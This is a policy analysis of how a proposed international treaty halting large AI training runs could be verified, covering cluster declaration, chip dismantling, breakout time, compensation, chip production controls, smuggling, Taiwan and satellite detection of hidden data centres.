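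The largest sites are also the most urgent, because 10,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in little more than a day, while 100 would need 117 days, almost all of the 120-day period.

But this would give owners of smaller clusters, and governments that wanted to cheat, more time to hide their chips. States could reduce this risk by requiring everyone to report on the same early date and staging only the moves and inspections. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent for starting with what inspectors can check. It left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect.

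### Universities, hospitals and supercomputers

A hospital with three eight-chip H100 servers that analyse scans has a covered cluster, although it trains nothing. It could ask its government to declare the server room, but the technical body might decide that there were too many such rooms and order the chips moved to a shared data centre. The patients' scans would then have to leave the building too. Article IV protects sensitive data that inspectors see when they review a training run, but Article V has no similar rule for data that moves with the chips. The hospital could not avoid the problem by moving one server to another site, because that would be splitting a cluster to escape the definition.

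Many universities already rent or share computing, so declaration would mostly be the data centre's job. The training limits would affect universities more. Marin, an open-source AI project that began at Stanford University, started training a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026. A foundation set up by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), reports that the run uses 11 GB200 NVL72 racks for about three months and will take about $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

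Those racks come to about 1,800 H100-equivalents and would be easy to register, but the training run would be illegal, at nearly three times the limit. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes earlier models trained with up to $10^{23}$ FLOP, and Marin could repeat that work only with inspectors present. The project has ten full-time staff, which is not many to prepare code, data and paperwork for two governments. Some of its science would fall outside the rules. Open Athena says that a related model for analysing DNA matched a much larger one with almost 2,000 times less training compute, which probably puts it below the monitored band.

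Scher and colleagues include "every supercomputer" among their examples of covered clusters, even those that scientists use mainly for weather or physics. This breadth is hard to avoid, because such machines can also train language models. Japan's Fugaku has no GPUs, yet researchers used part of it to train a language model with 13 billion parameters, released in 2024. By the usual formula, that took about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, enough to need approval under the treaty. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in Europe. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) is material for a course on the subject at Argonne National Laboratory.

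Under the draft, states should avoid keeping AI chips beside unrelated computers, so that inspectors have less to sort through. Many supercomputers combine the two by design, and separating them could mean rebuilding the machine. Scher and colleagues concede that separating them might not be worth the effort.

Secret government machines are a bigger problem. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has more than 40,000 accelerators, each about as fast as an H100, and is used mainly to simulate American nuclear weapons. It is a covered cluster, and Article V makes no exception for classified work. The United States would have to declare it and let foreign inspectors in, persuade China to accept a less intrusive check, or leave one of the world's most powerful computers outside the treaty. China would presumably want the same treatment for its own military machines.

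## Dismantling clusters or keeping them under watch

Once states have declared their clusters, they have to decide what to do with the chips. They could let the chips run under supervision, cut the fast links between them, switch them off and seal the power supply, scatter them over many sites, or destroy them. Owners generally lose more with each successive option, but a stricter measure doesn't always delay a cheater longer.

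In the 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters, including their own military ones, but did not say whether to destroy the chips afterward. Under the MIRI draft, operators would keep chips running where inspectors can verify their use, power them off where inspectors can't, and destroy only the chips they retire. Other drafters mostly want to restrict chips that stay in operation. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five would limit the links between chips, and four, including Aguirre's and Miotti's, would install kill switches. Koopmanschap and Barten's catalogue of measures does not include destroying declared chips.

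### From running chips to scrapped ones

Monitoring costs owners the least. A data centre that used to train models could run existing ones instead, and its customers might notice only that the models had stopped improving. But the chips would stay installed, connected and ready for training, so stopping a forbidden run would require inspectors to detect it and other states to act in time.

Slowing the links between chips would make such a run harder. With 2025 methods, training needs much more bandwidth between chips than inference does, so Scher and colleagues suggest slow network cables, which would let a cluster run models but not train them. This works less well on newer hardware. If inspectors slowed only the links between racks, a single GB200 NVL72 rack could still reach MIRI's training limit in about ten weeks, though it would need almost a century for a run the size of Grok 4's.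 Slowing the links inside the rack too would hurt inference, because the largest models don't fit on one chip. Developers are also learning to train over slow connections, as they did with Covenant-72B.

The MIRI draft's fallback is to power the chips off, with inspectors or approved devices checking continuously that they stay off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the simplest method, which is to unplug the data centre from its main and backup power supplies. Inspectors could probably confirm this from outside by measuring electricity use, as long as they knew about any generators on site. Unplugging the whole building would also stop any ordinary computers in it, so an operator could instead unplug only the AI servers, which inspectors could check with cameras or visits. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown reliable even when other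 checks fail, because the operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point.

A sealed cluster is easy to check but quick to restart. North Korea froze its Yongbyon reactor in 1994 under an agreement with the United States, and international inspectors monitored it with seals and cameras. In December 2002 the government removed the seals and expelled the inspectors, and about two months later the reactor was running again. The broken seals gave immediate warning, but nobody stopped the restart, and a sealed data centre could probably be running again in days rather than months.

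Scattering the chips would slow a cheater more. In 2024 xAI took 122 days to build Colossus, its first cluster of 100,000 chips, inside an existing factory building. A state that had to gather that many chips from around the country might also need about four months, even with a suitable site ready. But inspection would be nearly impossible, because 100,000 chips in groups of 16 would occupy 6,250 sites. The MIRI draft instead gathers the chips, partly because concentrated chips are easier to disable. Scher and colleagues also mention putting key AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. That would delay a cheater without multiplying the number of sites.

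Destruction has a small role in the draft. It applies to retired chips, and a state that leaves the treaty would have to either hand over its covered clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable.

### Breakout time

The main argument for destroying chips is that it would lengthen breakout time, the time a state would need to build the forbidden system after deciding to break the treaty. The other parties need that time to notice, agree on a response and carry it out.

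Nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take, but a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, gives a rough idea. With 8-bit arithmetic and chips at half their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would take:

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times (1.98 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.5} \approx 5.05 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 58\ \text{days}$$

The last column of the table adds ten years for a state that would first have to rebuild the chip industry. Scher and colleagues estimate that this could take "a decade or more".

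| H100-equivalents | Training time if the chips exist | Total time if the state must first rebuild chip factories |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 6 days | 10 years |
| 100,000 | 58 days | 10.2 years |
| 10,000 | 1.6 years | 11.6 years |
| 1,000 | 16 years | 26 years |

Most of the delay in the last column comes from closing the factories. If they stayed open and made five million H100-equivalents a year, they could replace 100,000 in about a week. Destroying only some of the chips doesn't help much, since a state that scrapped 90% of a million chips would still need only 58 days.

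States would also have to remove the chip-making machines from the factories they close. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, using imported machines and a process the company already knew. A state without the machines would need much longer. ASML delivered its first prototype extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2006, and chipmakers didn't begin mass production with the technology until about 2019.

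For a state with a very large cluster, breakout time could be shorter than the treaty's dispute procedure. Article XI gives an accused state five days to explain itself, and a million H100s would finish the example run in six days. Inspectors on site should notice much sooner, but their governments would have to be ready to act before the procedure ended.

Better training methods would shorten all these times. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after five years 100,000 H100s could match the example run in about six hours, and 1,000 could match it in 24 days. The research ban would therefore still be needed even if chips were destroyed.

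Adding chips during a halt also shortens the warning other countries would have if one cheated. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause between two rivals whose computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the weaker country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader in secret. Two years later, it would need only 5.74 months. A shorter warning time requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

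Gan treats these numbers as illustrative, and they depend heavily on assumptions about what each government values, but the general point seems right. It matters for Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China would pause for five years and keep audited clusters in use. A treaty that leaves clusters running needs a limit on how many more chips states can add, or faster ways to respond as the total grows.

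### Why MIRI would keep the chips

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place might make breakout time too short. But they think it is feasible to track the chips and verify their use, so they doubt that a longer breakout time is "clearly worth the cost of shutting off all AI chips". Keeping the chips would let people go on using today's AI. It would also give countries a reason to join, since only parties to the treaty could own AI chips in quantity.

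This is a reasonable compromise, though they admit they may not have struck the best balance. It depends on governments being willing to act within weeks, perhaps days. If governments aren't willing, they could see from good monitoring that they were about to lose, but they wouldn't act in time to prevent it.

Destruction also has a weakness, because it removes only the chips that inspectors know about. A state that secretly kept 10,000 H100s could finish the example run in 1.6 years whether or not everyone had destroyed their declared chips. Rivals that still had millions of chips could restart their own programmes and overtake it, but if they had scrapped their chips and closed the factories, the hidden cluster might be the most powerful in the world. Arms controllers have long had the same worry about very deep nuclear cuts, since a few hidden warheads matter more when everyone else has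 none.

A treaty that destroyed all the chips would also leave researchers little hardware for the safety research that would make the halt useful. In Gan's model, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9 if both countries carry out matching safety research and can verify it.

### What a dismantling clause would need

Even if most chips are kept, states will need to agree on how to scrap some of them. The MIRI draft requires "CTB-approved methods" (the CTB is the Coalition Technical Body) and leaves the details to an annex. Earlier treaties suggest some of what that annex should include.

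The annex would first have to define a disabled chip. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the ships to scrap by name and defined scrapping. Navies had six months to make most of these ships unfit for combat, for example by removing the guns and either the side armour or the main engines. They had eighteen months to finish scrapping them by sinking them, breaking them up or converting them into targets. Locking a chip with software or removing a cable would be like removing a ship's guns, because the owner could undo it. Shredding the whole package would destroy both the processor and the memory beside it.

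The annex should also be strict about conversion. The naval treaty let the United States turn two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, and carriers soon proved more important than battleships. Converting a training cluster to inference could similarly leave a country with the more important capability if AI research comes to depend mainly on running models.

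Without a rule on broken chips and spare parts, an operator could report 5,000 chips as faulty, store them and repair them later. Article V therefore treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, and bans salvaging or reselling parts without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to encourage owners to hand them in. But the article covers only the chips. A state could scrap them and keep the building, electrical transformers, cooling and network equipment ready for new ones, which would save it months if it rebuilt the cluster.

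The order of destruction matters because one side could gain an advantage partway through. Suppose the United States has ten million H100-equivalents and China has one million. If each destroys 100,000 a week, China will have none after ten weeks and the United States will still have nine million. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead required states to destroy percentages of their most dangerous stocks by set dates: 1% after three years, 20% after five, 45% after seven and everything after ten. Using percentages wouldn't solve the problem here, because with 99% destroyed on each side, the United States would have 100,000 chips left and could finish the example run in 58 days, while China, with 10,000, would need 1.6 years.

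Equal ceilings would suit China better. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut to the same limits in three stages over seven years, but they started from roughly similar arsenals. Equal limits on chips would require the United States to make nearly all the early cuts. The naval powers chose a fixed ratio, allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Many Japanese officers resented this, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It might be least risky for both sides to start by switching off, on the same day, all the chips due for destruction. They would then cut the larger stock to the size of the smaller one before reducing both together. Either side could still restart its remaining chips within days, so inspectors would have to watch them until they were destroyed.

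Dismantling also can't go faster than inspectors can find the chips. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the smallest covered clusters, although Article V sets a 120-day deadline for all covered clusters. It would also make sense to destroy the largest clusters first. Deadlines may still slip. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline, though chips should be much easier to destroy.

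Finally, each side needs proof that the other has done what it promised. Under START I, American crews chopped B-52 bombers into pieces and left them in the Arizona desert for 90 days so that satellites could photograph them. Satellites cannot identify shredded chips, so inspectors would have to check serial numbers against the register, test a random sample to make sure the chips were not dummies, and watch the shredding before they signed a certificate. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention also watched weapons being destroyed on site.

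Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. To destroy them all in two years, inspectors would have to process nearly 28,000 a day. If they missed half a percent, about 100,000 chips would survive, enough to complete a training run like the example in roughly two months.

### Costs and compensation

Companies have invested heavily in these clusters. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. American investors would therefore lose much more than Chinese ones if states scrapped the hardware.

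Much of the financial damage would come from the training limit, whatever happened to the chips. Investors are funding these data centres partly because they expect better models, and the treaty would stop most of those models from being built. Monitored clusters could still earn money from existing services. Powering them off would end that income, which is why *The Closing Window* expects it to make restraint significantly more costly. Doctors, programmers and other users would lose any model too large to run on the remaining hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the costs to industry and financial markets but put no figure on them.

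A temporary shutdown could also cost owners most of a chip's value. AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years, and Scher and colleagues think it would realistically take two to five years to develop secure ways to monitor them remotely. If the chips had to stay off until then, many owners might prefer to sell them to the government. The loss might be smaller under the treaty than it would be today, because the draft also restricts research on faster chips that would make the old ones obsolete.

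In the United States, the compensation the government owed would depend partly on whether it seized chips or ordered them switched off. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. It would probably apply if officials seized chips and moved them elsewhere, but an order to switch them off might not count as a taking. In 1942 the government closed most American gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the mine owners nothing, partly because it had not taken possession of the mines. A shutdown lasting decades would give data centre owners a stronger argument for compensation than the mine owners had.

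Even when a government destroys property, it does not always have to pay the owner. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to cut down ornamental cedar trees to protect nearby apple orchards from a disease, without paying for the trees' value. The government could argue that AI chips are a much greater danger than the cedars were. The chips' owners would presumably answer that officials had encouraged them to build the data centres and that the danger remained unproven.

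Buying the chips would be expensive but possible. If each of the 20.2 million chips were worth as much as an H100 in 2025, roughly $31,000, the total would be about $630 billion. That is less than a tenth of what the US government spends in a year, and it includes chips in other countries. Owners would want the pre-treaty price, since the treaty might make their chips almost worthless. The estimate leaves out buildings, power plants, lost profits and broken contracts. Companies whose contracts fell through might get nothing. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a buyer who lost a valuable steel contract when the government requisitioned the supplier's output.

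Lenders would also have a lot at stake. In 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with NVIDIA chips as collateral, and in 2025 Meta arranged about $27 billion of outside financing for a single data centre project in Louisiana. If the government bought such chips at a fair price and destroyed them, the owners could repay at least part of their loans. If it ordered the owners to switch the chips off and paid them nothing, the lenders would be left with collateral that nobody could use. Buying and destroying the chips could therefore damage credit markets less than an unpaid shutdown, though it would be harder to reverse.

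## Controls on making and selling new chips

A treaty that dealt only with existing clusters would soon miss most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth in 2023, but the estimate does not yet include sales of NVIDIA's latest chip, Rubin. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. If that continued, a complete register of chips on the treaty's first day would cover only 38% of the world's capacity after one year and 15% after two.

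A treaty would presumably slow this growth, because companies could still buy chips to run old models but not to train bigger ones. States also couldn't ignore older chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

ASML's lithography machines print circuits onto silicon wafers, mostly at TSMC's plants in Taiwan. TSMC cuts the wafers into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. About eight weeks before shipping, a packaging plant joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Another company then builds the chips into servers, and a data centre operator installs them.

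Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor every stage from fabrication onwards, along with key inputs such as lithography machines. The draft leaves the methods to an annex, but the table suggests what inspectors could count at each stage.

| Stage | Main companies | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines | Machines sold, and where each one is |
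| Logic fabrication | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced production | AI wafers, and the good and faulty dies from each |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron; CXMT and XMC in China | Stacks sent to each packaging plant |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Finished chips, by serial number |
| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell and many others | Chips received and chips sent out |
| Installation | Data centre operators | Serial numbers, against the treaty's register |

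Advanced packaging is probably the best place to start controlling AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging and over 90% of high-bandwidth memory (by value), but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Nearly everything on a packaging line would be an AI chip, while inspectors at a logic plant would have to pick out AI wafers from a much larger number for phones and other products.

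Inspectors could also check the records of one production stage against those of another. NVIDIA's Blackwell chip contains two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so a packaging plant that received two million dies and eight million stacks would have enough for a million chips. If it reported 950,000, inspectors would ask to see the scrap from the other 50,000. Packaging always ruins some chips, but 50,000 Blackwells are equivalent to more than 100,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under two months.

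NVIDIA's sales records would not be enough to track new chips. Its chips account for a little over 60% of total computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, and Google and Amazon designed most of the rest. They make chips mainly for their own data centres, so there may be no sale to record. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips, equivalent to two million H100s.

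### China's own production

China has a separate chip supply chain, and the United States would want to verify its output. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from NVIDIA.

Memory is the main constraint. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. About 510,000 more depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of NVIDIA's output. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) names lithography equipment as the other hard bottleneck.

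The remaining 750,000 chips are a problem for inspectors because this model, Huawei's Ascend 950PR, uses a slower and more common kind of memory. Scher and colleagues suggest recognising AI chips partly by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory, and starting with the factories that make it. That would miss half of Huawei's production. Although the 950PR is meant for inference, a treaty could hardly exclude it.

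A 4% share is more reassuring to people who want the United States to stay ahead than to people who want to prevent any forbidden training run, because the equivalent of 880,000 H100s would fill almost nine clusters of 100,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that China already has a cluster equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That cluster could theoretically match Grok 4's training run in 72 days, but it would take longer in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than NVIDIA's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers helping on site, but went back to NVIDIA.

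China's output could also grow a lot during a decades-long halt. Epoch calculates that, under an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Inspectors would therefore need access from the start to CXMT, XMC and SMIC, which fabricates Huawei's logic dies.

### What Article VI requires

Under Article VI, inspectors would track each new AI chip until it is installed in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips, so its owner would lose money by delaying the inspectors.

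The article doesn't mention unfinished chips. If NVIDIA produces 23 million H100-equivalents a year and each takes 16 weeks from fabrication to shipping, about seven million are in production at any time. Inspectors would have to count these dies and half-built chips as well as the finished ones on the treaty's first day. Otherwise, a state could complete them elsewhere.

The rules on sales depend on the goods and the buyer.

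| Goods | Sales within or between parties | Sales to anyone outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed approval, with tracking | Presumed denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the United States and China both agree | Presumed denial |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for them | No restriction | Only with the technical body's authorisation |

The presumption of approval would reverse American policy, because China would be a party to the treaty. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that exporting three million of NVIDIA's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Under the treaty, China could buy these chips by default if it installed them where American inspectors could monitor them.

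A country outside the treaty could still rent chips in a member country's data centre, where the usual monitoring would apply. Scher and colleagues say that states could also ban such rentals if necessary.

The rule in the last row of the table covers much more than AI chips. Article II defines a chip as advanced if it was made with a 28-nanometre or newer process, and TSMC has offered 28-nanometre chips since 2011. Read literally, the rule would require an international body's permission to export an ordinary phone to a country outside the treaty. A general licence for consumer goods would fix this.

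### Why equipment gets stricter rules

A chip factory can keep producing long after its first AI chips have worn out. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry with imported machines, and then leave.

American export controls have worked better on chipmaking equipment than on finished chips, which supports treating equipment more strictly. Controls on lithography machines have kept SMIC well behind TSMC. Epoch expects that, until at least the end of the decade, SMIC will be unable to print transistors denser than a 5-nanometre-class process allows. Controls on finished chips have been widely evaded. Smugglers can move a few servers in a van, but a lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to install it.

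But the equipment rule would give each of the two governments a veto over the other's chip industry. China could stop ASML from supplying TSMC's plants in Arizona, and the United States could keep the best machines out of China for as long as the treaty lasted.

It's also unclear which machines the rule covers. The same lithography machine can print AI chips or phone chips, and most advanced production has nothing to do with AI. A company could argue that a machine bought for phone chips is unrestricted, then use it for AI chips later. If the rule covers every machine that could make AI chips, the United States and China would have to approve the expansion of most of the world's advanced chip factories. The drafters could require inspections of what a factory produces as a condition of leaving its machine purchases unrestricted.

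### A cap on output, or a ban

Article VI lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would allow owners to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but not to build a stockpile that would shorten breakout time.

If the world's stock of AI chips has grown 2.6-fold since Epoch's estimate for late 2025, it is now about 40 million H100-equivalents. Replacing a fifth of that stock each year would take eight million H100-equivalents, about a third of what NVIDIA alone is expected to produce in 2026. Limiting production to replacements would therefore mean a very large cut.

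The Council acts by consensus, so it could set a cap only if both the United States and China agreed. The draft does not specify whether the cap would count chips or computing power, which can grow at different rates. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google's chips that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, while the computing power of those shipments doubled. The Council would also need to limit production capacity, because a cap on output would leave idle factories intact, and a state that left the treaty could run them at full speed again.

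Scher and colleagues would consider banning all new AI chips if states could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. A ban would make violations easier to recognise, since any new AI chip would be illegal and nobody would have to track millions of legal ones. Inspectors would still have to visit factories to check that they made only other kinds of chip. The damage to other industries might be fairly small, because AI uses nearly all of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but little of the advanced logic.

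The main drawback of a permanent ban would come later, as existing chips wore out and people gradually lost the AI services that the treaty was supposed to let them keep. A permanent ban therefore seems hard to justify if monitoring works. A temporary ban is more plausible, and the draft already comes close to one, since every factory must stop making AI chips until the technical body can track them.

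### What smuggling shows

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

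Epoch combined two estimates of chip smuggling. The first started from indictments and news reports, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch adjusted this for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The biggest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's median guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

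In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of NVIDIA chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. In another, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the rest went. Most of the allegations in Epoch's data have yet to be tested in court.

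Both cases concern chips that had already left the factory, which supports Article VI's requirement to track chips until they are installed. The Megaspeed count is also encouraging, because comparing imports with installed chips was enough to reveal the gap. Inspectors would make that comparison routinely under the treaty.

American officials have been trying to stop chip smuggling into China, where selling smuggled chips is legal. As a party to the treaty, China would have to stop this trade. That should reduce ordinary smuggling, but it would not help if a government wanted the chips for its own secret project.

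The treaty would also have to work much better than export controls do. The smuggled chips were only about 3% of the world's total, which is tolerable if the aim is to preserve an American lead. But if they were gathered in one place, they could do as much computation in nine days as it took to train Grok 4.

Advance notice of export controls gives buyers time to stockpile. Before American limits on high-bandwidth memory took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Countries that expected a treaty could do the same with chips, memory and machines. Negotiators could discourage this by agreeing early on a date from which every new purchase had to be declared.

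### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a useful precedent for monitoring factories. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of ground-launched missiles, and each could station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, in Russia. They could patrol the perimeter, watch the exits and inspect railcars as they left, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the private company Hercules. Monitoring at both sites continued until May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

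So an American company can host a rival's inspectors for years. But the inspectors' job in Utah was much simpler than it would be at a chip factory. Hercules had stopped making the relevant rocket motors in June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect, so inspectors only had to confirm that none came out. Votkinsk was harder because it still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled a banned one. Even there, inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile. Inspectors at a chip factory couldn't do that, because a chip fits in a pocket.

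INF inspectors also stayed outside the factory buildings. Inspectors at a chip plant would have to go inside, since an operator could record good dies as faulty and sell them later. The INF Treaty is therefore a closer precedent for banning production than for monitoring it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a better comparison for monitoring, because it accounts for nuclear material in working plants and publishes guidelines for designing plants that are easy to inspect.

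### Taiwan

Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and most governments do not recognise as a state. Taiwan could not simply sign the treaty, because China would object.

Taiwan has dealt with a similar problem over nuclear power. It was an original member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but stopped being a party after the People's Republic took over its seat at the United Nations in 1971, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. It is also not a member of the IAEA. But Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission says Taiwan remains committed to the treaty, and Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. In 1998 it accepted the agency's stronger inspection measures through an exchange of letters. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could likewise declare itself bound by the AI treaty and admit inspectors.

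This seems legally workable, but the nuclear arrangement has depended heavily on American pressure. Taiwan ran a secret nuclear weapons programme despite the inspections, and the United States made it shut the programme down in 1988. TSMC is far more valuable to Taiwan than its reactors were, and the MIRI draft gives China a veto over the technical body that would inspect TSMC. Taiwan would probably insist on inspectors from countries other than China and on strict limits on what they could report to Beijing.

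The arrangement would also have to settle how Article VI applies to trade with Taiwan. If Taiwan counts as outside the treaty, ASML's sales to TSMC would face a presumption of denial, and TSMC would have no duty to refuse customers in other non-member countries. If Taiwan counts as part of China, the United States would be making a concession on Taiwan's status, which the arrangement is meant to avoid. A separate agreement could give Taiwan the same trading rights and duties as a party without calling it one.

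## Finding undeclared clusters

Controls on new chips don't cover chips that left the factory before the treaty began. A state could declare most of its stock and run the rest in secret. Even 10,000 hidden H100s could exceed MIRI's training limit in little more than a day.

In Appendix D of the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues divide the search into two jobs. Each government has to find the clusters on its own territory, including those of companies that ignore the rules. The other parties then have to check that it hasn't missed any or hidden some of its own. A government looking for private clusters can demand records, question staff and search buildings. Foreign inspectors have much less power, and the state they are checking may be working against them.

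### What a state could hide

The table sets Scher and colleagues' judgements beside the outward signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe for the three middle sizes.

| H100-equivalents | How hard to find | Approximate power | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 100 MW | Very large site with its own substation |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
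| 1,000 | Unclear | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on a hospital |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 100 kW | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 16 kW, or 26 kW with cooling | Extra air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That threshold assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. They say that if a state is trying to hide one, other parties can't rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

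The size of cluster that matters will also shrink as training methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, then in a little over four years 1,000 chips could do the training that takes 100,000 today. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before production controls or checks inside declared sites do. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the amount of computing chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. After five years at that rate, a hidden cluster of the same speed would use about a tenth of the electricity.

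Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, was more hopeful. He reviewed the record of nuclear inspections and concluded that, with some preparation, checking compliance with AI rules would be no harder than problems arms controllers had already managed. He was considering AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips, so his conclusion offers little reassurance about the bottom two rows.

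### Satellite and thermal images

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat often reveals a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need roughly 2,000 square metres of floor area, less than a third of a football pitch. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building would look suspicious.

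Their evidence for the 10,000-chip line comes from a classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. They acknowledge that this is a single study using open sources, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Satellites can photograph a state's territory without its permission. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but a state can close its airspace to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on published lists of data centres, which vary in accuracy. An image won't show what is in a building, though, and inspectors would need to know where to look. Epoch AI has combined images with permits and company documents to locate sites holding about 15% of the world's frontier chips, although it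 looked only for large sites.

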